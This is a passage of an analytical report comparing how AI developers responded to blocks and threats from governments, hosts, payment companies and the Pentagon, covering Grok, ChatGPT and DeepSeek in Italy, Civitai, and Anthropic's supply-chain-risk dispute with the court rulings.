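On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding better safeguards, but it found that their replies relied too much on users to report abuse. Fable 5 was also halted after a demand failed.

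All three governments restored access within about three weeks, on somewhat different terms.

| Country | Length of block | What the government received | How it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 5 days | A promise to remove image-manipulation tools | A technical assessment by several agencies, then monitoring |
| Malaysia | 12 days | X's confirmation that it had added the required safeguards | A meeting with X, then monitoring |
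| Indonesia | About 22 days | A letter from X listing safeguards, limits on features and stricter enforcement | Continuing verification by the ministry |

The Philippines got the broadest promise with the shortest block on Grok, so a longer block doesn't always lead to better terms. The country's cybercrime agency said that Grok would no longer use "any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Read literally, that would end harmless photo editing too. Darang (2026), in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, reports that the cybercrime agency and the telecommunications regulator led the technical assessment.

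Malaysia relied more on what the company told it. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator acted on X's explanations and "initial confirmation". The regulator had another way to apply pressure, since it had appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*.

Indonesia gave the clearest warning of another block. The official in charge called the company's letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, and said the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations. The threat was believable because Indonesia had already blocked Grok once. But Indonesia didn't announce the standard Grok had to meet, so xAI couldn't know how many bad images would lead to another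 block.

The blocks may have changed Grok only in certain countries. X had announced further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", which allowed xAI to satisfy one government without making Grok stricter elsewhere. The Reuters journalists tested Grok in the United States and Britain in late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. Their results show that xAI had not fixed Grok everywhere, but are weak evidence of whether it kept its promises in Southeast Asia.

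xAI may have responded to governments that controlled a small part of its market because a regional filter takes little effort to add. It may also have worried that other countries would copy them. RSIS saw the start of a regional pattern after the first few blocks. Each new block made the next government's threat easier to believe.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an emergency order for OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did nothing to keep young children off ChatGPT. A software fault had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details earlier that month. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

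On 12 April the Garante published the conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining its use of personal data, state a legal basis for training on it and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask for corrections. The Garante set later deadlines for a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign.

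ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had published more information, created a form for objections and added an age question. The Garante had asked for a way to correct false statements about people, but OpenAI told it that it couldn't make such corrections inside the model and offered to delete information instead. The Garante accepted this for the time being.

Most of the changes were to notices, forms and the sign-up page rather than to the model, so OpenAI could make them in weeks and the Garante could check them by visiting the website. OpenAI also introduced a setting that let users everywhere keep their chats out of training. It may already have been planning that setting, but the Italian dispute gave it a reason to hurry.

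The Italian market can't have been worth much to OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI later said a fine of 15 million euros was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than a million euros. OpenAI had more to fear from the rest of the European Union, which applies the same privacy law. By mid-April the French and Spanish authorities were examining ChatGPT, and European regulators had set up a joint task force. A fix made for Italy could therefore protect OpenAI's business in a much larger market.

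The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and announced the 15 million euro fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failed to inform users properly and lacked adequate age verification. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

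The conditional halt achieved more in four weeks than the fine did in the following three years, partly because the Garante asked for less in April 2023 than the law might require. It let ChatGPT return before deciding whether OpenAI could legally train on people's data at all, which was the question that could cost OpenAI the most.

### Italy and DeepSeek

The same authority, the Garante, had much less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where the data came from and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante found the answer unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

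DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but at least some people could still reach its website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its best-known model, R1, so Italian companies could keep running their own copies despite the order. DeepSeek did most of its business elsewhere and offered its chatbot for free, so losing Italy cost it little money. It doesn't appear to have changed its use of personal data in response.

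South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more than Italy's with a milder measure. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea at the regulator's request, while existing users kept their access. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores in late April. Market size doesn't explain the difference, because South Korea has a smaller population and economy than Italy. DeepSeek could evidently meet such privacy demands, but it had accepted the South Korean regulator's right to make them, whereas it denied that European law applied.

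Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case against DeepSeek in June 2025 because the company didn't warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The largest penalty it could have imposed was a fine of 10 million euros.

DeepSeek gave in to a threatened fine after an actual block had failed. By then it was presumably more willing to deal with Italian officials, and they were asking for something easier. A company can write a warning quickly, while a dispute over storing data in China could force it to rebuild its service. But a warning doesn't make the chatbot more accurate, and these commitments didn't resolve the privacy dispute.

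### Civitai's host and its payment companies

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating models and use them to make pictures. In 2023 it relied on a company called OctoML to run the models, which OctoML did on machines rented from Amazon. On 5 December that year, the technology news site 404 Media revealed that OctoML's executives had said internally that some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography".

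That same day, Civitai introduced two safeguards, described in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. One blocked requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. The other changed how the models responded to sexual requests, to stop them from depicting children. In 404 Media's tests, the first safeguard blocked requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus but allowed requests for some other celebrities.

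OctoML then added its own filter, which blocked sexually explicit pictures of anyone. A Civitai employee complained that the filter would probably block harmless pictures too. The filter let OctoML limit what its machines produced without changing the models.

OctoML soon ended the relationship altogether. No public evidence shows that it first told Civitai what would persuade it to stay. Civitai's new safeguards had not saved the arrangement, and it no longer had any reason to improve them for OctoML. Civitai asked its users to complain to OctoML and looked for another host. By Saturday, 9 December, it said it had found a possible replacement and might be able to offer explicit pictures again the next day.

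OctoML's executives had known about the problem before 404 Media reported it, so new information about the pictures doesn't explain why OctoML left when it did. Publicity made the pictures much more damaging to OctoML, since other customers and the public could now blame it. In the halter's formula, d rose suddenly, and OctoML preferred to lose Civitai's business. Leaving protected OctoML, but Civitai could still take the same models elsewhere.

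#### Payment companies in 2025

Companies that process card payments can cut off the money that keeps a model running, though they can't switch off the model itself. They had more influence over Civitai than OctoML did. In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content to satisfy them, but its card processor still stopped serving it in May because the processor didn't want to support a site with explicit AI-generated pictures. Civitai then banned models that imitate real people, citing new laws as well as pressure from payment companies.

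A website can replace a host more easily than a card processor, because nearly all processors depend on the same few card networks and must follow their rules. Civitai's users could still pay in other ways, such as cryptocurrency, but many customers won't bother. Civitai nevertheless kept its adult content, which had helped make it popular, and gave up the models of real people, which was a smaller loss.

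The ban removed a serious source of abuse from one site. But users had downloaded many of the models, and by July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon used the same kind of threat against Anthropic to demand fewer restrictions on a model. Anthropic had relaxed some of its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a later court opinion.

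This demand was clear, and Anthropic could have met it by signing a document. The contract it lost was also small compared with its business. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) puts the contract, signed in July 2025, at $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 80 times that.

The Pentagon's wider threat was to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was reportedly the first US company to receive it publicly, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.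 Anthropic replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The threat to use the Act also suggested the Pentagon would struggle without Claude, which made the threat to apply the label a little less believable.

Hegseth carried out the first threat anyway. He made the formal finding on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon by then, so the department had another supplier.

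#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In a brief to an appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that one label rested on a general law about government purchasing and the other on a law specific to the military. The courts have disagreed about the labels.

| Date in 2026 | Military purchasing law (court in California) | General purchasing law (court in Washington) |
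|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the label | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to pause the label |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules the label unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The appeals court upholds the label, 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The March ruling also blocked the instructions about Anthropic that President Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In August, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after applying the label. She thought a department that really feared sabotage would not have done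 this.

The Washington court weighed the harms differently. In April it compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges' interference in military purchasing during a conflict, MeriTalk reports. It also expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), so it promised to hear the case quickly.

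In September the majority decided the Pentagon had enough evidence of a national security risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

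Henderson's distinction matters beyond this case because customers can't plan for a hidden fault that a supplier could trigger in wartime. The Pentagon, by contrast, knew about Anthropic's restrictions in advance and could buy another model. But a military customer may consider even a known restriction dangerous if the model refuses an order halfway through an operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association, argues that the ruling extends the label to more kinds of conduct and leaves contractors less certain of what is allowed.

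The label under the general law therefore remains in force, and Lin's ruling against the other label also stands. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

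None of this has made Anthropic drop the two restrictions. The company could wait for the courts because the label, unlike the June order on Fable 5, didn't cut off its other customers' access to any model. If the full court upholds the label, though, the Pentagon's next threat against another supplier will be easier to believe.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Market size explains little about how developers responded to these threats. OpenAI made changes for Italy, which brought it less than a million euros, and xAI made promises to the Philippines within days, while Anthropic refused the demands of a customer worth $200 million. This fits the bargaining formula, in which a loss matters only relative to the burden of making the fix. A small market can also matter because of its neighbours, as Italy probably did for OpenAI.

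Demands that could be checked seem to have helped more. The Garante could see whether OpenAI had published a notice, and OpenAI knew when it had done enough. Apple could test Grok before approving it, but the standard of "substantially improved" allowed a product that still failed often. Measuring a refusal rate requires repeated tests with new requests, and journalists did much of this testing on Grok after Apple and the governments had restored or approved it. The Pentagon's demand was very clear and still failed, so clarity does not guarantee success.

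Civitai is the clearest example of how much alternatives help a developer facing a cutoff. It gave in to payment companies it couldn't easily replace, but it found a possible replacement for its host within days. DeepSeek could rely on its users outside Italy. xAI had its website and X, but it couldn't put an ordinary app on most iPhones without Apple, which may be why it kept revising Grok until Apple approved it.

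Developers gave up what they valued least. OpenAI added forms and notices but kept training on personal data, while Civitai dropped models of real people but kept its adult content. xAI reduced the abuse but kept image editing in at least some places. Anthropic had already relaxed the terms it was willing to relax, so the Pentagon's demand concerned only the two restrictions Anthropic had decided to keep. The Pentagon case was therefore a harder test of leverage than the others, and it doesn't show that Anthropic can resist any threat.

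These six cases can't show how often threats work, because they are all disputes that became public. A developer that gives in to a private threat will seldom announce it. Apple's threat to Grok would have stayed unknown if NBC News hadn't obtained the letter. The senators made the same demand of Google, but what Google told xAI, if anything, is not public. Threats that developers quietly ignored are just as hard to find, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the rate among these cases.

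The six disputes are also too few and too closely connected to distinguish among the four possible explanations. Apple and the three Asian governments all pressed xAI over the same defect in the same month, so each may owe part of its success to the others. The Garante's experience with OpenAI may have influenced how it treated DeepSeek.

| Who threatened or halted | Demand | What the developer could lose | What it changed | Who checked | Whether the fix held |
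|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, against xAI | Better moderation of sexualised images | iPhone downloads and updates | Limits on image editing | Apple, then journalists | Partly: far fewer images, but some continued |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, against xAI | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes | Users in three countries | Promised or added safeguards | The governments, partly on X's word | Unclear in those countries |
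| Italy's Garante, against OpenAI | Privacy notices, ways to object, age checks | Italian users and perhaps other EU markets | Notices, forms and an age question | The Garante | Mostly, though age checks remained in dispute |
| Italy's Garante, against DeepSeek | An explanation of its use of personal data | Italian users | Nothing known on privacy; clearer warnings for another authority | The competition authority, for the warnings | No privacy fix to test |
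| OctoML, against Civitai | No condition made public | Its image generator, for a short time | Two safeguards, before OctoML left | 404 Media | Partly: some celebrity requests still worked |
| Payment companies, against Civitai | Less explicit or abusive content | Card payments | Stricter rules and a ban on models of real people | Payment companies | Copies of banned models moved to another site |
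| The Pentagon, against Anthropic | Permission for all lawful uses | A $200 million contract and work with defence contractors | Nothing | Courts reviewed the label | No change to test |
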